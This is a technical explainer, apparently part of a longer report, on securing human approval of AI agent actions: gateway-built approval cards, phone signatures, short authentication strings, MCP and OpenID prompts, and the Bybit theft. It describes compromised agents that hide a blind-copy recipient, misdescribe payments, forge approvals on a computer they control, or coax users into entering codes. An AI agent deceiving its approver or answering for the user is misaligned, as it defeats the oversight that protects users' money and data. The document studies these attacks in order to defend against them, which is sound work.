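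## Showing the request and taking the answer out of the agent's reach

An exact action record protects Dana only if she sees its contents and nobody else can answer for her. A "yes" in the agent's chat meets neither condition, and a card whose text the agent wrote doesn't meet the first.

### Where chat replies and agent-written cards fail

Many products pause for approval inside the program that runs the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that the approval is then only a signal between pieces of software on one computer. An agent with enough control of that computer can produce the signal itself or switch the pause off. Vendors restrict what the agent can do on the computer, often successfully, but the approval is no more secure than those restrictions.

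Sending the approval request to Dana's phone puts her answer out of the agent's reach, but if the agent still writes the text, it can misdescribe the action she is approving. Kodathala and colleagues analysed this kind of approval card with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. They proved that the phone signs the digest of the action the gateway will execute, but Tamarin also found an attack in which the user agrees to the description while her signature approves a different action.

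Agent runtimes give developers little help in building a better approval card. Of the ten in the same study, only OpenClaw came with one that exposes invisible characters and limits the length of the text.

### A hidden blind copy

In one of the study's examples, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent prepared the email but added a blind copy to an outside address. Its description of the email correctly gave the file, the boss's address and the subject line, but left out the blind copy.

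Kodathala and colleagues gave this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved the email. They then gave the same models a card the gateway had built from the action record. Its title listed both recipients, a warning line gave their number, and the agent's description appeared in a box marked as untrusted. All 15 refused. One model that had approved the email because the action "matches the user's request exactly" refused it after seeing the card, citing a recipient "the user never requested".

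More careful reading of the description would not have helped, since the second address wasn't in it.

ASU's gateway sends the card straight to the user's phone, and the agent receives only a reference number for the pending request. Because the agent chooses the values on the card, the layout has to keep those values from misleading the user. The gateway shows each value in quotation marks with its type, and replaces invisible characters with a visible marker. In one test request, 3,000 blank characters pushed a harmful command off the screen. The gateway replaced them with a short marker and a count, which brought the command back into view. Argument names that the agent chose appear in their own section with a fixed prefix, so an argument called "Verified by" can't pass for one of the gateway's labels. The page never redraws a card while the user is looking at it.

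### Simulated approvers

To measure the card's effect more widely, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected attack from AgentDojo. In each one, the agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to carry out the user's task. One simulated approver compared whatever it was shown with the task. Another accepted the agent's explanation whenever the screen showed one. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

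| What the approver sees | Approver who compares | Approver who trusts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. For an approver who trusts the agent, the full card improved on the description only when it left out the explanation. A gateway should therefore hide the explanation by default, as ASU does, or omit it. If Dana needs to know why the agent wants to pay, a link to the invoice would serve her better than the agent's account of it.

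Showing only the payee and amount, as a bank's payment app might, worked fairly well here. It did worse in a test where the agent described its actions honestly and the approver read only the main fields, missing some differences. In that test, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the shorter display and 6% with the full card, because the shorter display left out details such as an email's subject, body or extra recipient.

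The 3% figure is a best case because the comparing approver checks every character and never tires. Real approvers gain less. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers still approved many harmful requests after seeing the exact details.

### Language models as approvers

The study's evidence applies directly to products that send approvals to a language model. In it, 15 models from nine vendors each judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests in three forms: the agent's description, the card with the agent's explanation, and the card without it. With four runs per model, that made 6,120 decisions.

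From descriptions, the models refused 30% of the harmful requests. From cards that included the explanation, they refused 98%. Every model improved, though they differed in how many harmless requests they also refused. These five show the range:

| Model | Harmful, refused from description | Harmful, refused from card | Harmless, refused from card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
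| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 100% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |

The models caught every hidden recipient, false account of the action and value padded with blank characters when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the agent's description. They did refuse 96% of requests with look-alike web addresses from the description alone, because the agent had copied the suspicious address into it. An agent trying harder to deceive would presumably have left the address out. On the card, the hardest requests were those with a plausible substitute in plain view, such as an account number with two digits swapped, and the models refused 88% of these.

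Across all models, the card also led to refusals of 16% of harmless requests, while the description led to none. The test emails and uploads contained placeholder text to avoid using real content, and in 88 of the 103 refusals, the models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the gain in security, because the models would still have caught 92% of the harmful cards if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

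Even a 2% rate of wrong refusals could be a nuisance at work, where nearly all requests are harmless. A company with 1,000 harmless requests a day would get 20 wrong refusals at that rate and 160 at 16%. The 2% comes from only 11 requests, so a company would have to measure its own rate.

Removing the agent's explanation from the card made no measurable difference to these models, which seem to have relied on the gateway's fields. That is encouraging, but only three of the harmful requests tried to pressure the approver, for example with urgent language or text addressed to the reviewing model. An attacker who kept refining such text might succeed more often. A model that reads cards looks useful for screening requests before they reach Dana, but much less suitable as the only approver of a large payment.

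### Why the agent's own computer is not enough

A good approval card is useless if the agent controls the screen it appears on. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no procedure can fix this as long as the approver can use only the agent's computer.

Suppose the agent completely controls Dana's laptop, and every message between her and her bank passes through that laptop. Whatever procedure the bank uses to let Dana approve a payment, the agent can carry out her part of it, answering each message as she would have if she had agreed. The bank receives the same messages either way, so any rule that accepts Dana's approval also accepts the agent's imitation of it. Extra questions, longer forms and repeated confirmations don't help, because the agent can complete those too.

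The proof assumes that Dana and the bank share no secret at the start. A password would not get around the proof, because Dana would have to type it into the laptop, where the agent could read it and attach it to another payment.

The bank therefore needs something outside the agent's control. Usually this is a second device, though a visit to a bank branch would also do. Having such a device is necessary but not sufficient. Breckenridge and colleagues show that a secure procedure exists exactly when two links both hold:

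- **Between person and device:** the device can show Dana something the agent can't read, or Dana can tell the device something the agent can't forge.
- **Between device and service:** the bank can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the bank something the agent can't forge.

If the link between Dana and her device fails, the agent can pose as Dana to the device. If the link between the device and the bank fails, the agent can pose as the device to the bank.

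A physical button secures the link between person and device only if it comes with a trusted display, because an agent that controls the display can get Dana to press the button for the wrong payment. Alternatively, a private screen can show Dana a short code to type back. The next section compares these codes.

The link between device and service usually depends on attestation, a signed statement from the manufacturer that a genuine device created a particular key. Without it, the bank can't tell a key on Dana's phone from one the agent made. The one-time enrolment code that a bank clerk hands to Dana seems to be another way to secure this link, because the agent never sees the code if her phone sends it directly to the gateway. However, the code wouldn't prove that the phone keeps the key in secure hardware.

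Breckenridge and colleagues also consider an approver who wants to let the agent approve requests for her. If Dana can copy the key out of her device, she can give it to her agent to save time, and later blame the agent for a payment she regrets. To prevent this, the attestation must also show that nobody can extract the key. Dana might not care about this for her own small firm, but a company whose rules require a manager's personal approval should care.

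### Emailed codes, security keys and hardware wallets

Most login devices fail at least one of these requirements when used to approve an action.

| Device | Person and device | Device and service |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email or text message | Fails | Fails |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Fails | Fails |
| Push-approval app (Duo Mobile) | Holds, on favourable assumptions | Fails |
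| Security key without a screen | Fails | Holds |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a suitable app | Holds | Holds |
| Countersign phone app | Holds | Holds |

Emailed codes fail for the reasons already seen with Circle's wallets. An authenticator app's codes don't show the action either. The app calculates them from a secret that the service displays as a QR code during set-up, so an agent that controls the screen at that moment can calculate the same codes.

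Security keys protect logins well but, surprisingly, fail here because they have no screen. Dana's key keeps its private key in secure hardware, supports attestation and requires a touch, but the laptop controls both what the key signs and what Dana reads while she touches it.

Duo Mobile shows the action on the phone. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that it signs what it shows, since its code isn't public. It still fails because the bank receives only Duo's report that the user approved, with no proof of where the key is. A bank that trusts Duo to check the key and report honestly could get strong protection on Android, but it couldn't verify this itself or prove the approval to anyone else.

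Ledger's wallets have their own screens and physical controls. The rating describes what the hardware can support, but somebody would still have to write an app that displays the action and signs it with the device's attested key. Most existing Ledger apps use keys that the owner can restore from a written recovery phrase. Those keys protect an honest approver but can't prove who approved, because an owner could enter the phrase into software the agent controls.

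### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that an ordinary phone can satisfy both conditions. At enrolment, the app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware and sends the service the public half, along with evidence from Google or Apple that a genuine copy of the app created the key. When an action needs approval, the app displays the action as text. The user confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, the hardware signs exactly the text on the screen, and the service checks the signature.

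The app requires a biometric check because software can imitate a tap. Agents that operate phones often use accessibility features, which let one app read another's screen and press its buttons. The fingerprint sensor sends its readings directly to secure hardware, where an agent can't fake them.

The display is less secure, because the app relies on the phone's operating system to show the text accurately on both systems. On Android, the app blocks other apps from drawing over the approval screen, and with every approval it requests fresh evidence that the system is unmodified. That evidence can't reveal an attack on the system's core since the phone last started. Apple's evidence doesn't show whether someone has removed the iPhone's built-in restrictions, and on the iPhone the app, not the hardware, confirms the biometric check. Android once offered a prompt that the secure hardware drew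 itself, but Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues want both companies to provide such a prompt.

Countersign has no procedure yet for replacing a lost key. The researchers also leave open whether people read and understand the text before approving it. Kumaresan (2026) proposes an unrelated protocol, *counter-sign*, in which the agent signs a statement of what it intends to do and a person authorises it.

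### When a second device adds protection

The experiments on ASU seem to contradict this. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results matched in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 other comparisons. The three differences arose because only ASU offered standing grants, so the second device had no measurable effect.

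The two studies make opposite assumptions about whether the agent interferes with the computer's screen. In the ASU experiments, the agent could request any action and write any explanation, but it never interfered with the screen, so a card on the computer was bound to work as well as one on the phone. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls the screen, which makes a card on the computer worthless. Kodathala and colleagues draw the same distinction, and they justify using the phone by the threat it guards against, not by their attack rates.

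Whether Dana needs the phone therefore depends on what her agent can reach. If the agent runs on a separate server and can't touch her laptop, a trusted card on the laptop gives her most of the benefit. If it runs commands on the laptop or operates her browser, she should approve requests on a device it doesn't use. The phone also produces a signature that the bank can later show to a third party. Nobody has tested whether people notice more when they read a request on a separate device.

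### The Bybit theft

A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit involved no AI agent, but it shows how much an approval depends on the display. Thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars on or about 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people. They reviewed transactions on the website of a separate company, Safe{Wallet}, and the thieves attacked that website. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia that traced the attack to altered code in Safe{Wallet}'s cloud storage and found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe{Wallet}'s later findings that the attackers got in through a developer's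 workstation, timed their activity to fit the developer's schedule and planted the code on 19 February. The code affected only Bybit's wallets, as the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* notes, so other customers would have seen nothing odd.

The approvers saw a routine transfer to the expected destination, but according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, they were approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains that the transaction replaced the program governing the wallet with a malicious one.

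Requiring three approvers didn't help, because all three relied on the same website. They would have been an independent check only if at least one had read the transaction from another source.

The Bybit approvers did have another device, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they signed without verifying the full details on their hardware wallet. Trail of Bits also blames blind signing, in which users sign data that the hardware wallet can't display in readable form. If the approvers were signing blind, checking the device more carefully might not have revealed the problem. They needed a display that decoded the transaction independently of the website and stated in plain words that control of the wallet would change. This is why a Ledger wallet satisfies Breckenridge and colleagues' conditions only with an app that displays the action.

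An approval gateway can have the same weakness. ASU's gateway serves the approval page, so someone who altered that page could show Dana one card and get her signature on another. Kodathala and colleagues state that their guarantee of informed consent assumes the page shows the request accurately. Countersign reduces this risk by showing the request in an app whose authenticity the service can check, but an attacker who got malicious code into the official app would defeat that check.

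### Prompts in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol already gives developers a standard way to ask users a question. A server (the program that provides a tool) can pause a request and have the client (the user's application) ask the user. The current version of the rules, the protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), is dated 28 July and offers two modes.

In form mode, the server writes a message and the client displays it with fields to fill in. The client must make clear which server sent the request and let the user decline. Kodathala and colleagues tested this mode in the protocol's Python software. A message containing hundreds of invisible characters reached the client unchanged, and text that imitated trusted labels also got through. In another test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both went ahead after the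 user accepted. The client should expose hidden characters and mark the message as written by the server, and the server should tie each answer to one action record.

The researchers cite the previous version of the rules, from November 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in its release candidate notes that, under the July version, a server may prompt the user only while handling a request from the client. The client now returns the answer when it repeats the original request. Both changes make it easier to trace a prompt to the call that caused it. However, the server can still write any message, and the rules require it to tie the prompt to a user and a client but not to an exact action.

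URL mode is better suited to approvals. The server supplies a web address, the client shows the full address and asks for consent to open it, and the user deals with the server directly on that page. The client must open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it. The server must check that the person on the page is the one whose request led to the prompt. Otherwise, an attacker could send the link to somebody else and get them to complete the step. The "accept" that the client returns means only that the user agreed to open the page, so treating it as approval of a payment would be a serious mistake.

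Dana's bank could use URL mode to show her a card built from the bank's own action record. But the rule that the model can't read the page works only if the client follows it. If the agent controls the client or the browser, the page is as exposed as any other window on the laptop, and Dana would have to open it on her phone.

### The CHEQ draft

Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) designed the protocol in *CHEQ* specifically for confirming an agent's actions. They were mainly concerned with honest errors, such as an agent booking business class after a long conversation about fares, or inventing an account number.

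In Dana's case, the agent would send the payment request to the bank as usual. The bank would hold it and return three web addresses: one for a confirmation server, one that identifies the pending payment, and one where the agent can collect the result. Dana's browser would open the confirmation server, where she would log in. That server would fetch a signed description of the payment directly from the bank and show it to her. If she agreed, the server would add its own signature and return the description to the bank. The agent would learn only the outcome.

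Under this arrangement, the agent does not control the wording of the request. The arrangement can also keep private data from the model, since the agent could ask only to "transfer funds" and Dana could then enter the account number on the bank's own page. The signed description includes the names and explanations Dana saw as well as the values, which would help in a later dispute.

The draft protects less well against a hostile agent. The web addresses pass through the agent, so Dana has to recognise the genuine confirmation server. The draft accepts a successful login as enough proof of identity and doesn't check that a person is present, so an agent operating her logged-in browser could confirm the payment itself. The final signature comes from the confirmation server rather than Dana, so anyone who relies on it has to trust that server. A suggested voice version would read the request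 aloud through software that may run alongside the agent, which would lose much of the separation from the agent. Requiring a passkey on Dana's phone at the confirmation step would fix most of these problems.

CHEQ is not ready to build on. The draft by Rosenberg and colleagues still leaves the signature format and detailed specification blank, and it expired on 22 April 2026 without a revision. The idea still appears in *Evidence Challenge* (Schrock, 2026), a July draft that lets a service tell an agent which signed approval is missing and mentions a CHEQ-style exchange as one way to obtain it.

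## Comparing short authentication strings

When Dana approves payments on her phone, her laptop shows that the invoice session has requested a payment, and her phone shows a payment waiting for approval. These are usually the same request, but the phone could be showing one that somebody else started. Dana could check by comparing every field, but few people would do that several times a day.

A short authentication string reduces the comparison to a few digits or words. Each end computes the string from the data it holds, and Dana checks that the two strings match. If they do, both ends almost certainly hold the same data.

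A one-time passcode may also be six digits on a phone, but it has to stay secret because it proves only that whoever enters it could read a certain mailbox or device. Dana can read a short authentication string aloud in a crowded office without weakening it. She does need to be certain where each copy comes from, since an attacker who could replace the digits on one screen could make them match the other.

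### Why a shortened digest is not enough

The simplest way to make such a string is to compute the digest of the action record and reduce it to six digits. There are a million possible codes, so two payments picked at random have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing one.

A compromised agent can keep altering a payment until its code matches that of a different payment. Payments usually carry a free-text reference, and changing "Invoice 114" to "Inv. 114" produces a new code without changing where the money goes. To match the code of one particular payment to Alder, the agent would need to try about a million versions of a payment to another account, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

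If the agent can also vary the honest payment, it needs to try far fewer versions to find a match. Among *n* records there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might share a code. With *N* possible codes, the first match appears after about √(π*N*/2) records on average, which is about 1,250 for six-digit codes. That figure counts a match between any two records, but the agent needs an honest payment to match a dishonest one. Roughly a thousand versions of each give a million combinations and a 63% chance of at least one such match.

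A longer code would stop the search, but in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (2005), Vaudenay put the length needed for a plain digest at 160 bits, or sixteen short English words. People would not compare that many words for every invoice. The standard alternative also dates from 2005.

### Vaudenay's protocol

Vaudenay's solution makes both ends fix their data before either can know what the code will be. It uses a commitment, whose contents the sender can't change afterwards and the receiver can't read until the sender reveals them.

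Suppose Dana is enrolling her phone at a bank branch. The phone has to send its public key to the gateway over a network that an attacker may control, and a clerk sits at a screen connected to the gateway. With six decimal digits in place of the paper's binary strings, the steps are:

1. **Message and commitment.** The phone picks a random number, say 271 828. It sends its public key openly, along with a commitment that covers both the key and the number.
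2. **Reply.** The gateway picks its own random number, 604 113, and sends it to the phone.
3. **Opening.** The phone opens the commitment. The gateway checks that the contents fit the key it received in the first step.
4. **Comparison.** Each end adds the two numbers, dropping any seventh digit, and displays 875 941. Dana reads the phone's code to the clerk, who compares it with the gateway's.

Suppose an attacker on the network replaces Dana's key with another. The attacker must send the gateway a commitment to some number, say 500 000, before the gateway reveals 604 113. The gateway's code will therefore be 104 113. To make the phone show the same code, the attacker would have to send it 832 285 as the gateway's supposed reply. The attacker can't calculate that number without the phone's number, which the phone has not yet revealed, and so can only guess.

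The attacker could instead finish the exchange with the phone first and learn its number. That fixes the phone's code, but the attacker must then commit to a number for the gateway before the gateway picks its own, so the codes again match only by chance. Vaudenay proves that, with a suitable commitment scheme, a single attempt succeeds with probability at most 1/N plus a negligible amount, where N is the number of possible codes.

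The commitment can be a digest of the key, the six-digit number and a long random value. Without the random value, anyone could find the number by trying all million possibilities.

| Length of code | Trials to match a given record, plain digest | Trials until any two records match, plain digest | Chance per attempt, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 125 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | 1,250 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
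| 8 digits | 100,000,000 | 12,500 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

The last column assumes one attempt. If a code can arrive late, as it might by voicemail or postcard, an attacker can try to pair any run on one side with any run on the other. The bound then grows with the number of possible pairs. Ten runs on each side raise it to 100 in a million, and a thousand on each side make a match likely. Vaudenay calculates that five digits are enough for two parties limited to three attempts, which is about as secure as a bank card's PIN. A network of a million devices, each running the protocol up to a thousand times, would need about 50 bits to keep the risk to any one device near one in a thousand.

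Attempts that end before anyone compares a code must count towards the limit. An attacker who has seen both numbers knows whether the codes will match and, if they won't, can drop the connection and wait for Dana to try again. The gateway should treat repeated failed enrolments as a warning, even if no one has reported a mismatch.

*Security without Trusted Third Parties*, a 2025 conference paper on the same model, gives 20 bits, or about six digits, as an example length.

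### A code for Dana's payment

The same idea protects an action record. The gateway first stores the record for Alder's payment, and only then draws a random value. This program computes a six-digit code from both, using the record called `approved` in the earlier example:

```python
import hashlib, json, secrets

def short_code(record, fresh):
    line = json.dumps({"fresh": fresh, "record": record},
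                      sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"),
                      ensure_ascii=False)
    digest = hashlib.sha256(line.encode("utf-8")).digest()
    return f"{int.from_bytes(digest, 'big') % 1_000_000:06d}"

fresh = secrets.token_hex(16)    # only after storing the record
print(short_code(approved, fresh))
```

The record names the actor (session 8831 of the invoice agent), the target (Alder's account) and the scope (one payment of 480 euros before the expiry time). A change to any of these almost always changes the code. The agent can prepare a thousand versions of the payment, but it can't tell which of them will share a code, because the gateway hasn't drawn the random value yet. If the agent submits a different version, the gateway draws a new value, so each submission has a one in a million chance of producing a matching code.

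This simple version assumes that the phone has an authenticated connection to the gateway, as an enrolled phone should. If the agent could alter what reaches the phone, it could wait for the random value and then search for a false record with the same code. An older protocol, MANA I, has a similar weakness. Its sender transmits a message, then a short key and check value, and Vaudenay shows that an attacker who can delay the second transmission has time to find another message that matches them. Both ends must therefore hold their final data before anyone reveals the random value. If the connection may not be authenticated, both must also contribute to the value through a commitment.

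### Encrypted calls

ZRTP, a protocol for encrypting internet phone calls, relies on ordinary users to compare short authentication strings. The two phones agree on an encryption key by exchanging public values, but an eavesdropper in the middle could agree on a separate key with each caller and relay the conversation. Each phone therefore displays a short string derived from its key, and the callers read the strings to each other. If someone is intercepting the call, the phones hold different keys and the strings almost certainly differ.

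*ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011) explains why the phone that starts the exchange first sends a commitment to its public value. Without the commitment, an eavesdropper would see both callers' values before choosing their own, and could try values until the strings matched. With it, a 16-bit string gives the eavesdropper one chance in 65,536 of a match.

The callers don't have to repeat the comparison on every call. Their phones store a secret from each call and use it in the next, so an eavesdropper who missed the first call can't join a later one unnoticed. If one phone has lost its stored secret, the other must warn its user and recommend a new comparison. Callers who never compare strings get no assurance from the stored secrets, because the eavesdropper may have been on the first call.

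Zimmermann insists that a live person read the string at each end, because an attacker can easily forge a robot voice. That advice assumed listeners could tell a colleague from a machine, a much less safe assumption now that software can imitate a particular person's voice. ZRTP also allows a device to sign the string with a key the other end already trusts. Two automated systems should use that option, because a voice would not authenticate either of them.

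### Pairing over Bluetooth

Bluetooth devices use a similar method when both have a display. In the Numeric Comparison pairing mode, the devices exchange public keys and each picks a 128-bit random value. Next, according to *bluetooth pairing part 4* from Bluetooth SIG, the industry group that maintains the standard, the responding device computes a commitment from its random value and both public keys. The devices then reveal their random values, and each displays a six-digit number for the user to compare and confirm.

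Bluetooth's passkey entry mode also uses a six-digit number, which the user types into a device, so users can confuse it with the Numeric Comparison number. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Security*, researchers found that an attacker could get between two devices by running Numeric Comparison with one and passkey entry with the other. The attack works if the user types the comparison number in as the passkey and also accepts the pairing on the first device.

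A comparison code isn't meant to be secret, so it can't safely serve as a passcode. Some products don't make clear which of the two they are showing. An approval screen should label a comparison code as something to check against a second screen, and no field elsewhere should accept it as a passcode.

### Three sound uses

**Enrolling a device** is probably the best use, because one comparison protects every later approval. Vaudenay recommends the method mainly for establishing a public key, after which signatures made with that key can authenticate later messages. At the bank branch, a matching code shows that the gateway has registered the key on the phone in Dana's hand, but the clerk still has to check that she is Dana. The one-time enrolment token described earlier can control who may enrol, while the comparison detects a key changed in transit.

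When several requests are waiting, a short code can help users match a prompt to the request that caused it. If Dana starts a payment on the gateway's web page, the page and her phone can show the same code. She should refuse a prompt with a different code, because it comes from another request. When both screens have authenticated connections to the gateway, a random number assigned to each request would work nearly as well as a code computed from the record. Computing the code from the record adds protection if one of the screens has received the wrong record.

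**Comparing codes by phone** suits larger payments. Suppose Dana's bookkeeper asks her to approve a transfer. Dana calls the bookkeeper on a number she already has, and each opens the request on a separate device and reads out the code. A match shows they are discussing the same account, amount and expiry, including fields neither would think to mention. Calling a known number matters because the code doesn't identify the person reading it. Dana should still sign the approval on her own phone, since a spoken code leaves no evidence of her consent.

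### Binding messages in OpenID

A widely used login standard includes a version of the second use. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way for an application, called the client, to request a user's approval on a separate device. The client contacts the user's login provider directly, the provider sends a prompt to the user's phone, and the client collects a token if the user agrees.

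The client can include a `binding_message`, a short text that appears both on the phone and on the screen where the transaction began. Fernandez and colleagues recommend that it contain something like a random approval code, so the user can tell that the prompt on the phone belongs to that transaction. A stricter version for banks, the OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, gives the example of a shop's payment terminal. The terminal and the customer's phone each display a code, and the customer checks that the codes match before approving.

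The main threat there is that a fraudster starts a similar payment in the customer's name at the same moment. The customer may then receive two prompts, and if both are for similar access, only the code distinguishes them. The OpenID Foundation acknowledges that this relies on the customer to compare the codes. Where that risk is too great, it suggests passing the message to the phone as a QR code, so that software makes the comparison, or having the phone generate a temporary identifier for the customer to use at the terminal. A fraudster who knows only the customer's phone number would lack that identifier and couldn't start a payment.

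CIBA also has an optional `user_code`, a secret that the client must supply before the provider will send a prompt. This limits unwanted prompts, but the code is effectively a password, and an agent that stores it can trigger as many prompts as the provider allows.

The specification calls the field a message, and some developers use it for a description instead of a code. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose in the field. WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, has the agent's software write "Approve refund of $240 to order #8821". Plain wording is easier to judge than the name of a permission, but the client supplies the text, so it has the same weakness as any card the agent writes.

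Under the guide, the payment service should reject a token used for a different operation, but the guide's example requests only `payments:write`, which is as broad as the `payments.create` permission in Dana's token. Kodathala and colleagues list CIBA combined with Rich Authorization Requests among the existing designs that tie an approval to specific details. This would put the refund's amount and destination into the authorisation. The provider could then write the description from those fields and add a fresh code.

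Even a well-designed code works only if the approver can compare it with one on a second screen. The guide covers agents that work in the background, when the user may be asleep or away from the computer. An approver who receives such a request has only the phone and nothing to compare the code with, so the contents of the card have to provide all the protection.

### Number matching

Microsoft's Authenticator app uses number matching, the defence against streams of login prompts mentioned earlier. The login page displays a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into the app on their phone.

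Number matching doesn't help if somebody tells the user the number. A thief who has the password can start a login, phone the user while posing as the help desk, and read out the number on the login page. If the user types it into the app, the thief is logged in. A correct entry shows that the person with the phone knows the number, but not that they are looking at the login page themselves.

Number matching lacks a link between the phone and the computer where the login began. A passkey used on that computer provides this link and leaves no number for a caller to pass on. A company that has to keep number matching should tell staff to enter only a number they can see on their own screen, and its help desk should never read one out.

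An agent could do what the caller does with less effort. If it operates Dana's browser, it can start a login and write in the chat that she needs to enter 47 to continue with the invoices. Dana may believe she is helping with a task she assigned. Number matching also isn't designed for approving payments. Breckenridge and colleagues note that Microsoft Authenticator handles only sign-ins to Microsoft's own identity platform. The number isn't connected to anything the agent does after the login.

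### Approving with a code the agent cannot see

Breckenridge and colleagues describe another kind of code, which does have to be secret. It comes from a device whose screen the agent can't read, such as a hardware wallet. For Alder's payment, the procedure would be:

1. The bank sends the payment to Dana's device. The message may pass through her laptop, which the agent controls.
2. The device picks a new random code, records it with the payment, and shows both on its private screen.
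3. Dana reads the payment. If she agrees, she types the code into the laptop, which returns it to the device with the payment.
4. The device checks that the code and payment match its record. It then signs the payment, and the laptop passes the signature to the bank.

The agent can't answer for Dana because it doesn't have the code. It gets the code when she types it, but by then the code works only for the payment she has approved. If the agent sends the bank's request with a different account, the device shows her that account. If it gets a made-up request onto the device's screen, it also has to make up a code, which won't match anything in the device's record.

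An emailed passcode like Circle's lacks both protections, although the user also copies digits from one place to another.

An ordinary phone may not be a safe place to show such a code, because the accessibility features that agents use can expose its screen. Countersign's fingerprint or face scan avoids that problem.

The security proof assumes that an attacker can't guess a fresh random value, which is reasonable for a long value but not for six digits. *Formal verification of protocols based on short authenticated strings* (Delaune, Kremer and Robin, 2017) uses a model in which the attacker can guess short strings. The device should cancel a request after a few wrong codes. Three guesses at a six-digit code have a three-in-a-million chance of success, but an agent that could open a thousand requests would have a 0.3% chance overall, so the limits on pending requests are needed here too.

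### When people miss a mismatch

All these probabilities assume that someone compares the strings. Suppose an approver overlooks a mismatch, or confirms without looking, with probability *q*. An attack on a six-digit code then succeeds with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/1,000,000. If *q* is 5%, an attack is about 50,000 times as likely to succeed through the approver's mistake as through a lucky guess. Moving to eight digits would lower the probability of success by less than one in a million and could make approvers less likely to compare the codes carefully.

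Some people will probably compare the codes carelessly, given how many accepted a dangerous command in Anthropic's test of coding prompts. But comparing two codes is a different and simpler task, so that result doesn't give a value for *q*.

A commitment or a fresh random value makes people less likely to overlook a false code, because the attacker can't choose it. An attacker who can search through shortened digests can find a near match, such as a code with the same first two and last two digits, in about 10,000 trials, and a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. If the attacker can't choose the code, a false one is random. A random six-digit code differs from the true one in just one digit only 54 times in a million, so nearly every mismatch is obvious to someone who looks at it.

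Software can also compare the codes. Dana's phone can make her type the code from the gateway's web page and check it exactly, instead of asking her whether two codes match. She then can't approve out of habit without finding the other screen. This helps only if she takes the code from the page herself. As with number matching, a caller or an agent could otherwise read her the digits for a request she didn't start.

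### What matching digits leave unanswered

If the agent puts the wrong account number into Alder's payment before the gateway stores the record, every uncompromised screen will compute the same code from that record, and Dana and her bookkeeper will find that their codes match. The three people who approved Bybit's transfer could also have read matching codes to one another while approving a change that gave thieves control of the wallet. A code helps an approver find the right request, but the approver still has to read the account and amount on a trusted display.

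The comparison also fails if the agent controls both screens. If the agent operates Dana's browser and can draw over her phone's display, it can show the same six digits on both without finding a collision or breaking a commitment, so a longer code wouldn't help. This can happen by accident when software mirrors the phone on the laptop or an assistant operates both devices. Dana would then need to use a third device that the agent can't reach, or visit the bank.

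## Executing only the action that was approved

Dana has read and approved the payment to Alder on her phone. The bank must now receive exactly that payment, and only once. The agent is still involved, because in most designs it requests the action again after the approval arrives.

### One payment through ASU

In ASU, the payment goes through five steps:

1. The agent's session requests the payment. The gateway builds the action record, stores it, and gives the agent a reference number for the pending approval.
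2. Dana's phone loads the approval page from the gateway. Her passkey signs a challenge computed from the record's digest, the reference number and a new nonce.
3. The gateway checks the signature against the public key Dana enrolled. It also checks that she signed on the gateway's own page and that the phone verified her, for example by fingerprint.
4. The agent repeats its request and quotes the reference number. In one indivisible step, the gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "used".
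5. The gateway executes the record it stored in step 1.

Because the gateway stores the record first, it never has to rely on the agent for what Dana approved. The digest in the challenge ties her signature to the details of the payment. The reference number and nonce tie the signature to this request, so the agent can't reuse it when Alder sends another invoice for 480 euros. The checks in step 3 reject signatures made with anyone else's key and signatures that a lookalike website collected from Dana.

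Step 4 has to be indivisible because the agent may repeat its request twice at almost the same moment. If the gateway first read the status and then changed it, both requests could find the approval unused, and Alder would get 960 euros. A database can combine the check and the change in one command. This is one way to write it, with an invented reference number:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'used'
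WHERE id = 'approval-5521'
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND expires > now();
```

The gateway pays only if the command changed one row. When two requests arrive together, the database makes the second wait until the first has changed the status to "used". The second command then changes no rows, so the gateway refuses the request.

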